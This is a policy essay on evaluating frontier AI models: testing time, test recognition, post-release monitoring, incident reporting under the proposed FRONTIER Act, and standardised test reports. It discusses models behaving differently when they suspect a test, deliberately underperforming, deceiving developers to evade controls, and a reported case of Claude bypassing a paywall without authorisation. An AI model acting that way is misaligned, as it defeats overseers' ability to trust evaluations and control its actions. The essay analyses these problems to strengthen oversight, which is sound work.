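How much time testers have strongly affects what their results mean. More money can speed up some parts of a test. If each trial takes the agent an hour, 30,000 trials take about 12 and a half days with 100 copies of the agent running at once, and a little over a day with 1,000. Elicitation is harder to speed up because people have to study how the agent failed, think of something better and try again. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, so they could repeat that cycle only a few times.

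Commercial pressure tends to shorten the time available for testing. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives had called for faster testing and that the tests went ahead without appropriate security checks. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes AI systems as evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, so testers may have to spend part of a short testing period building new tests.

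A law could set a fixed period, such as the 45 days in Warner's latest bill. That is about 32 working days, compared with 20 in the EU's Code of Practice. A tester might spend the first week setting up and checking the version, three weeks on elicitation, a week running and grading the planned trials, and the last ten days on repeats, the developer's reply and the report. This should be enough for many tests of hacking or deception, but not for a study of whether a model helps novices with real laboratory work, because the experiments can take months.

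Developers would object that 45 days is a long time in an industry that releases new models every few months. Testing would delay a release less if testers got a nearly final version while the developer was still preparing the product. But if the developer made a major change on day 40, much of the testing would be out of date. The rule would need to restart the 45 days after a major change, require only a short check after a small one, and specify who decides whether a change is major.

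Another weakness of a fixed period is that developers may come to treat it as a maximum. If the agent's score is still climbing on the last day, the tester should be able to ask the oversight body for an extension. If the body refuses, the testers should report that they ran out of time before finding the limit of the model's abilities. On balance, 45 days is a reasonable default for a major new model. It is much better than a week, and a regulator could adjust it after seeing how much testers find in the final two weeks.

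### Models that recognise a test

More time does not help much if a model behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. Before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the AI Security Institute ran an alignment evaluation on a version of the model to test whether it behaves as its developers intend. The model considered that it might be in such a test in 96% of cases.

The 96% figure makes good behaviour in the test much weaker evidence about behaviour in ordinary use. It is not a rate of cheating, because a model can consider the possibility without believing it, and a model that does believe it may still behave as it would anywhere else.

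Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model behaves well in all 300 trials of an alignment test, but that it suspects a test in 96% of them. That leaves only 12 trials in which it apparently suspected nothing, so the 95% upper limit on its failure rate when it suspects nothing is about 22%, rather than the 1% that 300 such trials would give. The tester would have to run 7,500 trials to get 300 without suspicion at the same rate. Even then, the count would be right only if the model's written reasoning showed every time it suspected a test, and the few trials that seemed real to it may have been unusual in other ways.

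Testers should therefore report the two groups separately. If a model misbehaved in two of the 12 trials in which it did not suspect a test, and in none of the other 288, its overall failure rate would be under 1%, which would seem acceptable. Its failure rate in those 12 trials would be 17%. Twelve trials are too few to measure that rate well, but two failures among them would still be too many for a sensible developer to ignore.

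Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. If a model deceives its operators even though it suspects a test, the developer should not dismiss the result just because the situation was artificial. But the model might have treated the exercise as a game, so testers should read its reasoning before they conclude that it would do the same in real use.

In tests of ability, a model that suspects it is being tested may deliberately do badly. A low score on the practice networks could then mean either that the agent cannot hack them or that it chose not to. Testers can look for signs of deliberate failure, such as failing easy tasks after solving harder ones, or a sudden jump in the score after a little further training. Like poor elicitation, this possibility casts doubt on low scores but not on high ones.

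Testers can make their tests more realistic by using real tasks, ordinary cluttered files, and tools that respond as they would in an office. They can also compare a model's behaviour in obvious and disguised versions of the same test. A large difference would be a warning that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. A small difference would be only partly reassuring, because the model may have recognised the disguised version too.

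Much of this depends on being able to read the model's reasoning, which may get harder. The institute's tests before release indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. If a model stops writing down its suspicions that it is being tested, the measured rate of test recognition will fall even though the model recognises tests as often as before. A report that a model suspected a test in 10% of cases would be good news only if the testers also showed that its written reasoning was still a reliable guide to what it would do.

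## Testing a model after release

A test before release covers one version of a model, with particular tools and safeguards, over a few weeks. The version, tools and safeguards can all change after release. Once a model is released, testers can also study how it behaves with real users instead of setting it tasks it may detect as tests. Daniel Ho of Stanford University called testing before release important but "not enough" and urged lawmakers to add incident reporting, according to Biometric Update.

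### Why an earlier result expires

Suppose the hacking agent from the previous section gets into 44 of 100 practice networks, below the agreed limit of 50, and the developer releases it. A month later, the developer trains it further to make it a better programmer, which may also make it a better hacker. A customer then connects it to a program that scans networks for weak points. The testers never tried that combination, so their score of 44 no longer describes what the agent can do.

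A test result can also become outdated when the developer changes nothing. Someone may post a prompt online that defeats the safeguards, and thousands of people can use it the same day. New groups of users may make requests the testers did not think of or use languages they did not try. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in medicine. A device trained on data from one population can perform poorly in another, and its performance can change as the mix of patients shifts. A rule that requires new tests only when the developer alters the model would not cover these cases.

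Some failures are too rare to find before release. A model that gives no dangerous answers to 30,000 dangerous requests in testing could still have a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If it handles 20 million conversations a day and one in 10,000 contains a dangerous request, it receives 2,000 such requests daily. At that failure rate, it would give a dangerous answer about once every five days, or 73 times a year.

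### Repeating tests, measuring use and investigating incidents

Testing after release involves three different activities, and each answers a question that the others cannot.

Repeating the earlier tests shows whether a new version is more dangerous than the old one. Testers should keep the tasks, tools and elicitation effort the same, or they will not know what caused a change in the score. They also need to keep some tasks secret from the developer. Computers can do most of this work, so testers could repeat a basic set of tests after every update. But repeated tests cover only the dangers that somebody thought of the first time.

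Analysts can uncover problems in a released model by sampling real conversations and recording what people ask for, how often the model makes mistakes, and whether the filters work. The sample shows how common a problem is among ordinary users, though it may contain very few skilled attackers.

After an incident, investigators work out which version of the model was running, what the user asked, which tools the model had, and why nobody intervened. One incident proves that a failure is possible but is little evidence of how often it happens. Testers can then turn the incident into a new task and add it to the set of tests they repeat.

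### The October 2026 election test

A test of chatbots before the November 2026 midterm elections shows how much outsiders can learn about products already in use, and how easily a company can dispute the result. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the test from a firm called Dewey Digital. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the researchers took popular searches from Google's autocomplete and entered them word for word into seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

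In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. About a third of Claude's answers were outdated or wrong, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven products answered the same number of these questions, the other four averaged about 7%. The products refused, failed or gave no answer on 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

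Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). Programmers use this interface to build products on a model, and it can lack instructions and filters that the company adds to its public chatbot. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

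Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. The Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024) reports that testers who ran an earlier election test through developer interfaces acknowledged that these do not always give the same answers as the public chatbots. But if the nonprofit's reply is correct, the missing safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate. Readers could judge this if the nonprofit published the two sets of results side by side. Its October announcement named the products but not the model versions or interfaces, and promised the full methodology in a later report. Either way, the developer-interface results matter to any business that builds a voter guide on Claude.

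Other tests produced very different main figures. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reported on a study that found nearly a third of AI answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, gave six chatbots addresses in every American county and analysed more than 3,000 of their guides.

| Test | What the testers asked | What counted as a failure | Failures |
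|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times, early 2024 | Common voter questions, through developer interfaces | Experts rated the answer inaccurate | Half |
| Nix, September 2026 | Voting questions | Incomplete or outdated answer | Nearly a third |
| Gardner, October 2026 | Popular searches about voting logistics | Outdated or wrong on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan, October 2026 | A voter guide for a given address | No congressional district given for the address | 48% |

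The first and third rows, two and a half years apart, cannot show how much chatbots improved, because the testers asked different questions and counted different failures. Chatbots may have improved greatly. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have sent voters to an internet search instead of a chatbot, but that the tools were becoming more accurate.

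A report on a released model should therefore give the model version, the interface and the dates of the test. For a product like a chatbot, it should also give the language, whether the model could search the web, and what information the product had about the user. The last item matters because answers can differ between users, as Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*. With these details, another tester can easily check Microsoft's claim about Copilot by repeating the October questions on the current version and comparing the results.

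### Which changes need a new assessment

The FRONTIER Act deals only with catastrophic risks, so it would not cover wrong voting dates. For the risks it does cover, the act would require a developer to publish a new transparency report no later than the day it releases a new model or a "substantial modification" of an old one. The sponsors define a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Their examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a new feature.

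This definition is partly circular, because a developer has to report a new assessment if a change is substantial, and a change is substantial if it needs a new assessment. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days from enactment to write clearer criteria. Until then, developers would mostly decide for themselves which changes are substantial, since large developers must describe their own method for deciding this in their safety frameworks.

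The definition also concerns how a developer deploys a model, but many important changes are to the model itself. If a company trains its agent for another month and releases the result under the same name, it could argue that it deploys the agent exactly as before. Officials could reply that further training produces a new model, which needs a report anyway. The criteria should settle this by listing further training. They could also set a measurable trigger, such as a rise of five percentage points in the model's score on a fixed set of dangerous tasks. Developers would then have to repeat those tasks after each update to find out whether they owe a report.

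### What developers would have to report

The Act has several other duties for the period after release, and they apply to different companies.

| Event | Who must act | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident | Every frontier developer | 72 hours after it has good reason to believe the incident happened | Under secretary |
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every frontier developer | 24 hours after discovery | Law enforcement |
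| Risks from the company's own use of its models | Large developers | Every three months, or another agreed schedule | Under secretary |
| An earlier conclusion no longer holds | Licensed verifier of a very large developer | Seven days after the verifier decides this | Under secretary and developer |
| The government orders a new assessment | Very large developer or a licensed verifier | None stated | Under secretary |

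A critical safety incident occurs when someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, when a catastrophic risk causes harm, or when a developer loses control of a model. It also occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

The 72-hour deadline will often force developers to report before they understand what happened, so the sponsors let them amend a report later. But the 72 hours start only when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so a company that monitors its models badly may never have to report anything. Large developers must at least describe in their safety frameworks how they identify incidents, but smaller frontier developers don't have to.

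A recent case shows how unclear the definition is. In October 2026, Claude reportedly got around a paywall to reach Georgia voter data without authorisation, and Anthropic said the model had done this on its own (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization*). Georgia officials said that the data was publicly available and that Claude had not entered the voter registration system (Compton, 2026, *Claude AI accessed publicly available Georgia voter data, Anthropic confirms*). Nobody stole any weights, and the harm was nowhere near catastrophic, so Anthropic would have had to report the case only if an unauthorised step counts as "loss of control", which the sponsors do not define. Developers might have to report every agent that exceeds its instructions if the term is read broadly, which could overwhelm officials with trivial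 cases, but under a narrow reading officials would not hear of an agent's small unauthorised steps until it took a large one.

The clause that overrides state law has a second gap. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to report a "material failure of a safety mitigation", but the federal definition of a critical safety incident does not include such failures. If a company discovered that its filter against biological weapons had been off for a month, and found no sign that anyone had exploited this, it might not have to tell any government. Congress could close the gap by adding these failures to the federal definition.

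The 2023 framework from Senator Blumenthal's office was broader and much vaguer. Its incident reporting and public database were not limited to catastrophes, so the election errors and the Georgia case could both have qualified. But the senators did not set a deadline, define an incident, or say who would receive the reports. CSET suggested its work with the AI Incident Database, an existing catalogue of harms, as a starting point for classifying incidents. The FRONTIER Act does set deadlines, but it would make less information public. From 2028 the under secretary would send Congress and the president a yearly report containing only anonymised, combined information about incidents.

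### When an earlier conclusion no longer holds

A published jailbreak may not count as a modification or an incident, so the FRONTIER Act relies on verifiers to respond to it. Suppose a verifier concludes in March that a very large developer controls its risks adequately, and in May someone posts a prompt that defeats the developer's main safeguard. Once the verifier determines that its March conclusion is no longer valid, it has seven days to send a supplemental report. It must do the same if its recommended corrections would no longer be enough, or if something the developer told the government about its response has become untrue or misleading.

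This is probably the best rule in the bill for keeping results up to date, because it covers new information from any source. Its main weakness is that the seven days begin only when the verifier makes its decision, so a verifier could spend two months considering the prompt without missing the deadline. The under secretary could require verifiers to record when they first heard of a possible problem and to decide within, for example, 30 days.

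Officials who read about the jailbreak in a newspaper would not have to wait for the verifier, because the under secretary could order an extra assessment. The Act sets no deadline for the new assessment, so each order should include one.

Neither power applies to developers below the top tier. If the same prompt got past the safeguards on a smaller company's model, no verifier would have to reconsider, and the under secretary could not use this power to order a new review. A large developer would still have its yearly audit, but that auditor checks whether the company followed its own safety framework, which it might have done even though its safeguards failed.

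### Under-reporting of medical devices

American makers of medical devices have worked under a similar system for decades. They must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The deadline is five days if the problem needs urgent correction to protect the public. Device makers therefore have to report some near misses, which the FRONTIER Act mostly leaves out.

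Many medical device manufacturers report adverse events late. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a study of 4.4 million reports that the FDA received from manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. About 71% arrived on time and 14% arrived late, two-thirds of those by more than five months. The remaining 15% had missing or invalid dates, and BMJ Group's headline figure of over 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline includes them. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on the riskiest class of devices were late, compared with 6.9% for the safest. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so a regulator could reduce late reporting considerably by pursuing a few companies.

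These figures cover only reports that somebody eventually filed. Data from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) suggest how many are missing. Before the FDA set up a network of hospitals called MedSun, it received 0.045 reports per hospital. Hospitals in the network file about 7.5 a year each. GAO does not give a period for the earlier figure, and hospitals in the network may care more about safety than most. Even if 0.045 was a monthly figure, though, the increase would still be about 14-fold. Doctors' answers in the survey *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices* suggest why help with reporting makes a difference. Of the physicians surveyed, 68% cited not knowing how to report as a reason they might not do so, and 55% cited not knowing that they should.

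People also fail to report harm when a product works as designed. Surgeons used power morcellators, which cut tissue into pieces for removal, for nearly 23 years before the FDA received a report linking them to the spread of cancer, according to MassDevice. RAPS reports that officials at three healthcare providers told GAO that doctors would probably not have considered this reportable, because the device had cut and extracted tissue as intended. An AI model can also be working as designed when it writes code for a criminal. Reporting rules for AI should therefore cover harmful results as well as malfunctions.

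AI devices fit the FDA's system especially badly. Babic and colleagues found 943 reports linked to 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023, and fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of them. The data don't show that those few were the most dangerous, because their makers may have been more diligent about reporting, and nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how often people used each device. All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, and about a third lacked its date. The standard categories of malfunction, injury and death were also a poor fit for a device that works well on average but badly for one group of patients.

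The FRONTIER Act would have some of the same faults. Its incident reports must include the date, the reason the incident is critical, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. They do not have to include the model version or how many people were using it, although the under secretary could require both. Fines of up to $1 million a day should discourage late reporting, but only if someone discovers the delay. The editorial published with the BMJ study calls for active surveillance, in which officials look for problems in routine health records instead of waiting for reports. For AI, the equivalent records are the developers' logs.

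### What only the developer can see

An outside tester sees only the answers to its own questions, while a developer that keeps logs can see what millions of other people asked, which accounts tried the same attack repeatedly, how often a filter was triggered, and whether complaints rose after an update. In the election test, the testers could measure each model's error rate, but only the companies know how many voting questions their models receive. If ChatGPT received ten times as many as Claude, its error rate of one in ten would produce three times as many wrong answers as Claude's rate of one in three.

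Developers do not see all the ways people use their models. Once a developer releases a model's weights, people can run the model on their own computers, and the developer has no record of what they do with it. Some business customers also have contracts that stop the developer from keeping their conversations.

Where logs exist, privacy limits how much of them a developer can share. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and employees paste in confidential documents. Removing names is often not enough, because a description of a rare disease and a small town may identify the patient. In 2023 the senators proposed giving consumers control over their personal data, which might include a right to keep conversations away from testers. People with something to hide would be the most likely to use that right, so testers would underestimate misuse.

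Testers can answer many questions by reading conversations on the developer's premises and taking away only the totals. Suppose a regulator wants to know how often a chatbot gave an old registration deadline. The developer searches one million conversations about voting with an automated classifier, which flags 2,000 of them. An auditor reads 200 of the flagged conversations and finds the error in 150, so about 1,500 of the 2,000 contain it. The auditor also reads 500 unflagged conversations and finds the error in five, or 1%. At that rate, the classifier missed about 10,000 errors in the remaining 998,000 conversations. Because the sample is small, the number missed could be anywhere from about 3,000 to 23,000, but the developer's count of 2,000 is clearly too low.

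Investigators of an incident will usually need to read the conversation itself. They can do so under confidentiality rules like those that protect a developer's trade secrets, and the FRONTIER Act lets a verifier's public report leave out personal information. But the Act does not require developers to keep their logs for any set period. Deleting conversations after 30 days protects users, but an investigator who hears of an attack 40 days after the relevant conversation will find it gone. Developers could keep flagged conversations longer than ordinary ones, tell users that they do so, and let an auditor check that they flag only the conversations they say they do.

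## Sharing test results in a standard form

Developers tell the public about their tests mainly in model cards or system cards, which they publish with each new model. Each company chooses which tests to describe, how much detail to give and what counts as a pass. Customers often can't find out which of two models is more likely to help a criminal, even when both companies have tested for it. Missing tests are also hard to notice, because companies don't mention tests they never ran.

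### The same test in three reports

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti compared what three companies published in spring 2025 about the chemical and biological risks of their models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed at the time. All three companies used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Google gave an uncertainty range for its score but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human scores but no range.

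OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test designed by SecureBio. OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, where the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio later ran both models on its recommended version, where the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version probably no longer distinguished between good models. OpenAI had not broken any rule, because SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report, but readers were still left with the wrong impression that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

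Google compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and roughly the same on the other three. That comparison is still imperfect because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

Many developers publish less than these three companies. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards and found technical categories in more than 90% of them, but safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, checked the public documents for 14 popular image and video generators. Among those with a card, only OpenAI's two Sora models had dedicated sections on child safety and such images. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card. Their developers may still have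 had good safeguards, as the paper acknowledges, but outsiders could not tell whether they did.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest measurement of company reporting is an index run by researchers at Stanford and other American universities. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it after release. Several indicators concern testing, including whether a company has published the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat its risk tests, and whether it has named the outsiders who tested the model before release.

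Researchers asked 23 companies to fill in reports for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Only 30% agreed, down from 74% a year earlier. The researchers gathered the information themselves for six of the 13 companies they scored.

| Group | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
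| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The fall since 2024 is partly because the researchers changed the indicators, made some of them harder to meet, and added four companies that all scored badly. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

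A company can lose points for not disclosing its water use, so a low total score does not prove that it reports its safety tests badly. On testing specifically, Wan and colleagues found that companies usually published some results on risks but often gave outsiders too little detail to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

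The researchers do not expect market forces to fix many of these gaps. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences mainly to how much each company cares about transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. California's legislators took a similar view when they passed SB 53, the state's law on frontier models. In findings reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), they credited the major developers with publishing safety frameworks voluntarily but added that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

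### How one model can score 20% or 60%

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 hacking tasks, and the developer has promised to hold back any model that solves at least half. The tester runs the tasks with and without tools such as web search, and with one attempt or ten. With ten attempts, a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. These are the average scores:

| | One attempt | Ten attempts |
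|---|---|---|
| No tools | 20% | 37% |
| With tools | 29% | 60% |

With tools, the model always solves 20 tasks, never solves 35, and solves each of the other 45 one time in five. One attempt per task therefore gives an average score of 20 + 45 × 0.2 = 29. With ten attempts per task, the chance of solving each of those 45 tasks at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, so the average score rises to about 60. Without tools, the model always solves 15 tasks and solves 25 others one time in five.

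All four scores are accurate, and only the highest is above the developer's limit. Which score matters most depends on the danger. A hacker can see whether a break-in worked and try again, so 60% is the best guide to that risk. Someone following a model's laboratory instructions may be unable to tell which of ten answers is right, so the score for a single attempt may be more realistic for that risk. If a developer publishes only the 20% score, its report is accurate but omits the score above its limit.

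McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give a similar invented example in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. A model scores 47% under standard conditions, 53% with better supporting software, and 64% with that software, more time and the best of five runs. They want developers to report such variations side by side, or to state that they tried none.

### What a report should contain

STREAM is the most detailed of the reporting standards described here. Its 28 criteria cover tests that use a fixed set of questions or tasks on chemical and biological risks. Advice on the criteria came from 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. For each criterion, a grader gives a report one point, half a point or nothing. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend the standard to other risks, such as hacking.

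The table below shows how a tester might fill in a short report on the invented hacking model. It draws on STREAM and adds a few fields.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Version of 3 March, with the filters off. The weights match those of the released model. |
| Risk tested | Whether the model lets someone with no hacking skills break into an ordinary company network |
| Method | The tester wrote 100 tasks and kept them secret from the developer. A task counts as solved if the model retrieves a hidden file. |
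| Elicitation | Web search and coding tools, with ten attempts per task. Four people spent three weeks improving the prompts, and the score was still rising slowly when they stopped. |
| Sample size | 100 tasks and 1,000 attempts |
| Uncertainty | 60 tasks solved, with a 95% range of about 50% to 69% |
| Comparison | The previous model solved 41 tasks under the same conditions. Eight professionals tried 20 of the tasks and solved 14 on average. |
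| Who tested | An outside firm, for a fixed fee from the developer |
| Access limits | The firm could not fine-tune the model or read its reasoning. |
| Effect on release | The developer had set a limit of 50 before the test. It delayed the release until its safeguards had passed a separate test. |

A reader can learn more from these ten entries than from many long system cards. For instance, the entries show that the score was still rising and that the firm could not fine-tune the model, so the model's true ability is probably higher than 60%.

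STREAM asks for further detail on several of these points. If the tester used an earlier version of the model, the report should estimate how much the released version differs. If another AI model graded the answers, the report should identify it, because automated graders sometimes favour models from their own family. If the tester compared the model with people, readers need to know how they were recruited, how much time they had, and who they were, since "expert" could mean a professor of virology or a recent graduate.

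The report should also state whether the developer set its limit before or after seeing the result. In one of STREAM's examples, the developer decides in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level ability. A higher score would only be a reason to test further, since the questions are easier than real laboratory work.

STREAM's checklist does not cover who ran the test, what access they lacked, or whether the result affected the release. These details are essential when outsiders do the testing, so a legal standard should add them. It should also require developers to report on every risk in a fixed list, writing "not tested" and the reason where that applies. Otherwise the companies that test least will have the shortest reports and the fewest bad results to explain.

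When Reed and colleagues graded the three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, they found seven criteria that no report met. None included an example question, described elicitation fully, or set out what evidence would show that its conclusion was wrong. On each company's best-reported test, Anthropic at least partly met 11 of the 23 criteria that applied, OpenAI 11 of 20 and Google 5 of 19. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one company had at least partly met the criterion, so the companies could improve a lot by copying each other. The grades are more a baseline than a fair assessment, because all three graders had helped to write STREAM and the companies published their reports before it existed. The companies have released many models since then.

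### Five kinds of reader

Users need a few plain sentences about what the model gets wrong and what they should not rely on it for. A person asking a chatbot about medicine, for example, does not need to know how many attempts a tester allowed on each hacking task.

A bank that builds a customer service system on the same model also needs to know which version and which safeguards the testers used, because its own system may have different ones. It has to hear about changes to the model in time to repeat its own tests.

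Researchers want the full testing method in a form that a computer can sort, but they now have to extract it by hand. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website, has turned companies' model cards into trading cards so that people can compare models and look for gaps in the reporting. This would be unnecessary if companies all filled in the same fields.

The oversight body should see everything, including the secret questions, the failed runs and the passages the developer wants to withhold from the public. It should use this material to check what everyone else receives.

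The public, including journalists and voters, mostly needs to know whether a company tested for each serious risk, whether the model stayed within the company's own limits, and what the company did if the model exceeded them. A public database would let people track this over several years and compare companies. The entry for the hypothetical hacking model might record that an outside firm found it over the limit and that the developer delayed its release, without revealing how to hack anything.

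### The 2023 framework and the FRONTIER Act

The 2023 framework from the Office of Senator Blumenthal calls for plain disclosures and a public database, which would serve most of these readers. But it does not list what a test report should contain, and the senators' 2025 bill, S. 2938, does not provide for public reporting.

The FRONTIER Act lists what developers would have to report but does not create a database of test results. Developers would publish transparency reports on their own websites, covering each model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, as well as each assessment of catastrophic risk, its results, and the extent of any third party's involvement. The list does not mention elicitation, sample size or uncertainty, so a developer could probably comply by publishing just "20%" as the result for the invented model.

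The sponsors also want the information in a machine-readable format, which would let researchers collect it automatically. This helps only if every developer uses the same fields. If one data file has a column for the number of attempts and another doesn't, software can't supply the missing number. The under secretary could set formats for these reports, and so could require a form like the one above without going back to Congress. But the Act does not oblige the under secretary to do so, and Congress should change "may" to "shall".

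The reports must include assessments a developer carried out under its safety framework, but only large developers are required to have one. A smaller developer with a very capable model could therefore publish a report with nothing in it about risk.

The Act's ban on false statements is better. A developer could not knowingly make an inaccurate statement in a transparency report or "convey a false impression" about anything the report has to cover. A company that published the 20% score while knowing about the 60% might well break this rule, even though the 20% figure was correct. Reasonable statements made in good faith would not break it. Prosecutors would still have to prove what the company knew, so they would need records of every test, including unpublished ones.

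The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The FRONTIER Act would exempt verifiers' reports and the supporting materials that go to the government, leaving the public with the redacted versions on developers' websites. Developers may be more open with officials if they know rivals cannot request the file. But the Freedom of Information Act already protects trade secrets and confidential business information, so a blanket exemption could mainly hide merely embarrassing information. Congress could limit the exemption to what a developer may lawfully redact.

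### Laws already in place

California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. They must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role outside evaluators played. This list is very similar to the FRONTIER Act's, and SB 53 has the same weakness of not prescribing a format for test results.

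New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, places similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act before then, its ban on new state duties might block them.

Under European Union rules, companies share more detail with officials and business customers than with the public. The AI Act requires most companies that offer general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including information about testing, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also tell companies that build on a model what it can and cannot do. Developers of the riskiest models who sign the Code of Practice promise to send the AI Office a full report on each model and to publish a summary if that would help manage the risks. Wan and colleagues found that signatories of the code scored slightly higher on their index than other companies, mostly because they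 published more about how people may use their models. More open companies may also have been more willing to sign.

Two bills in Congress would put the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, in charge of disclosure by AI companies. Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford introduced the newer one, the AI Systems Transparency Act, in September 2026 (Targeted News Service). Gold (2026) reports in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that the FTC would enforce disclosure duties for certain AI companies.

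The same four senators had written to eight AI companies in December 2025 after reports that chatbots had encouraged children to harm themselves, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Sen. Britt signs onto letters demanding improved transparency from AI companies* (2025). In a letter released by Sen. Britt's office, they called model and system cards the "closest equivalent to nutrition labels" for AI and asked companies to keep disclosing safety problems as they arise. A law requiring such disclosure would cover harm to ordinary users, which the FRONTIER Act does not. Nutrition labels are useful because every manufacturer measures the same things per serving, but AI companies have not yet agreed on a common basis for measurement.

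The older bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, was introduced in the House in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. It would have the FTC set separate standards for what companies tell the agency and what they tell the public, according to Capitol Releases. Alston & Bird notes that a company that built a new model on a covered one would have to link to the original model's disclosures. This would help customers who may not know whose model they are using. The sponsors are more interested in training data than in tests, but separate standards for the agency and the public would work for both.

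### What standard reports could cost

Some details of a test are dangerous to publish, such as a sample question about a pathogen or a list of tricks that defeat a filter. STREAM lets a developer leave such details out if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and prints a statement from that party in the report. Readers have to trust that party, but this is better than having no outside check on the missing details. A developer can also black out the dangerous words in a sample question and still show readers how hard it is.

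Trade secrets raise a similar problem. Good elicitation depends on prompts and software that a company may have spent months developing and that a rival would like to have. Most readers only need to know, for example, that six people worked for eight weeks with certain kinds of tools, while the oversight body can look at the prompts themselves.

Publishing test questions spoils them, because they may end up in the next model's training data. Developers under pressure to improve a published score may also train for that specific test. If it tests for a dangerous ability, they may train the model to refuse the test's questions without making it refuse similar ones. Testers can reduce this problem by publishing one or two examples, keeping the rest secret and replacing some of them each year. Outside researchers then can't fully repeat the test, so someone with access to the secret questions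 has to repeat it for them.

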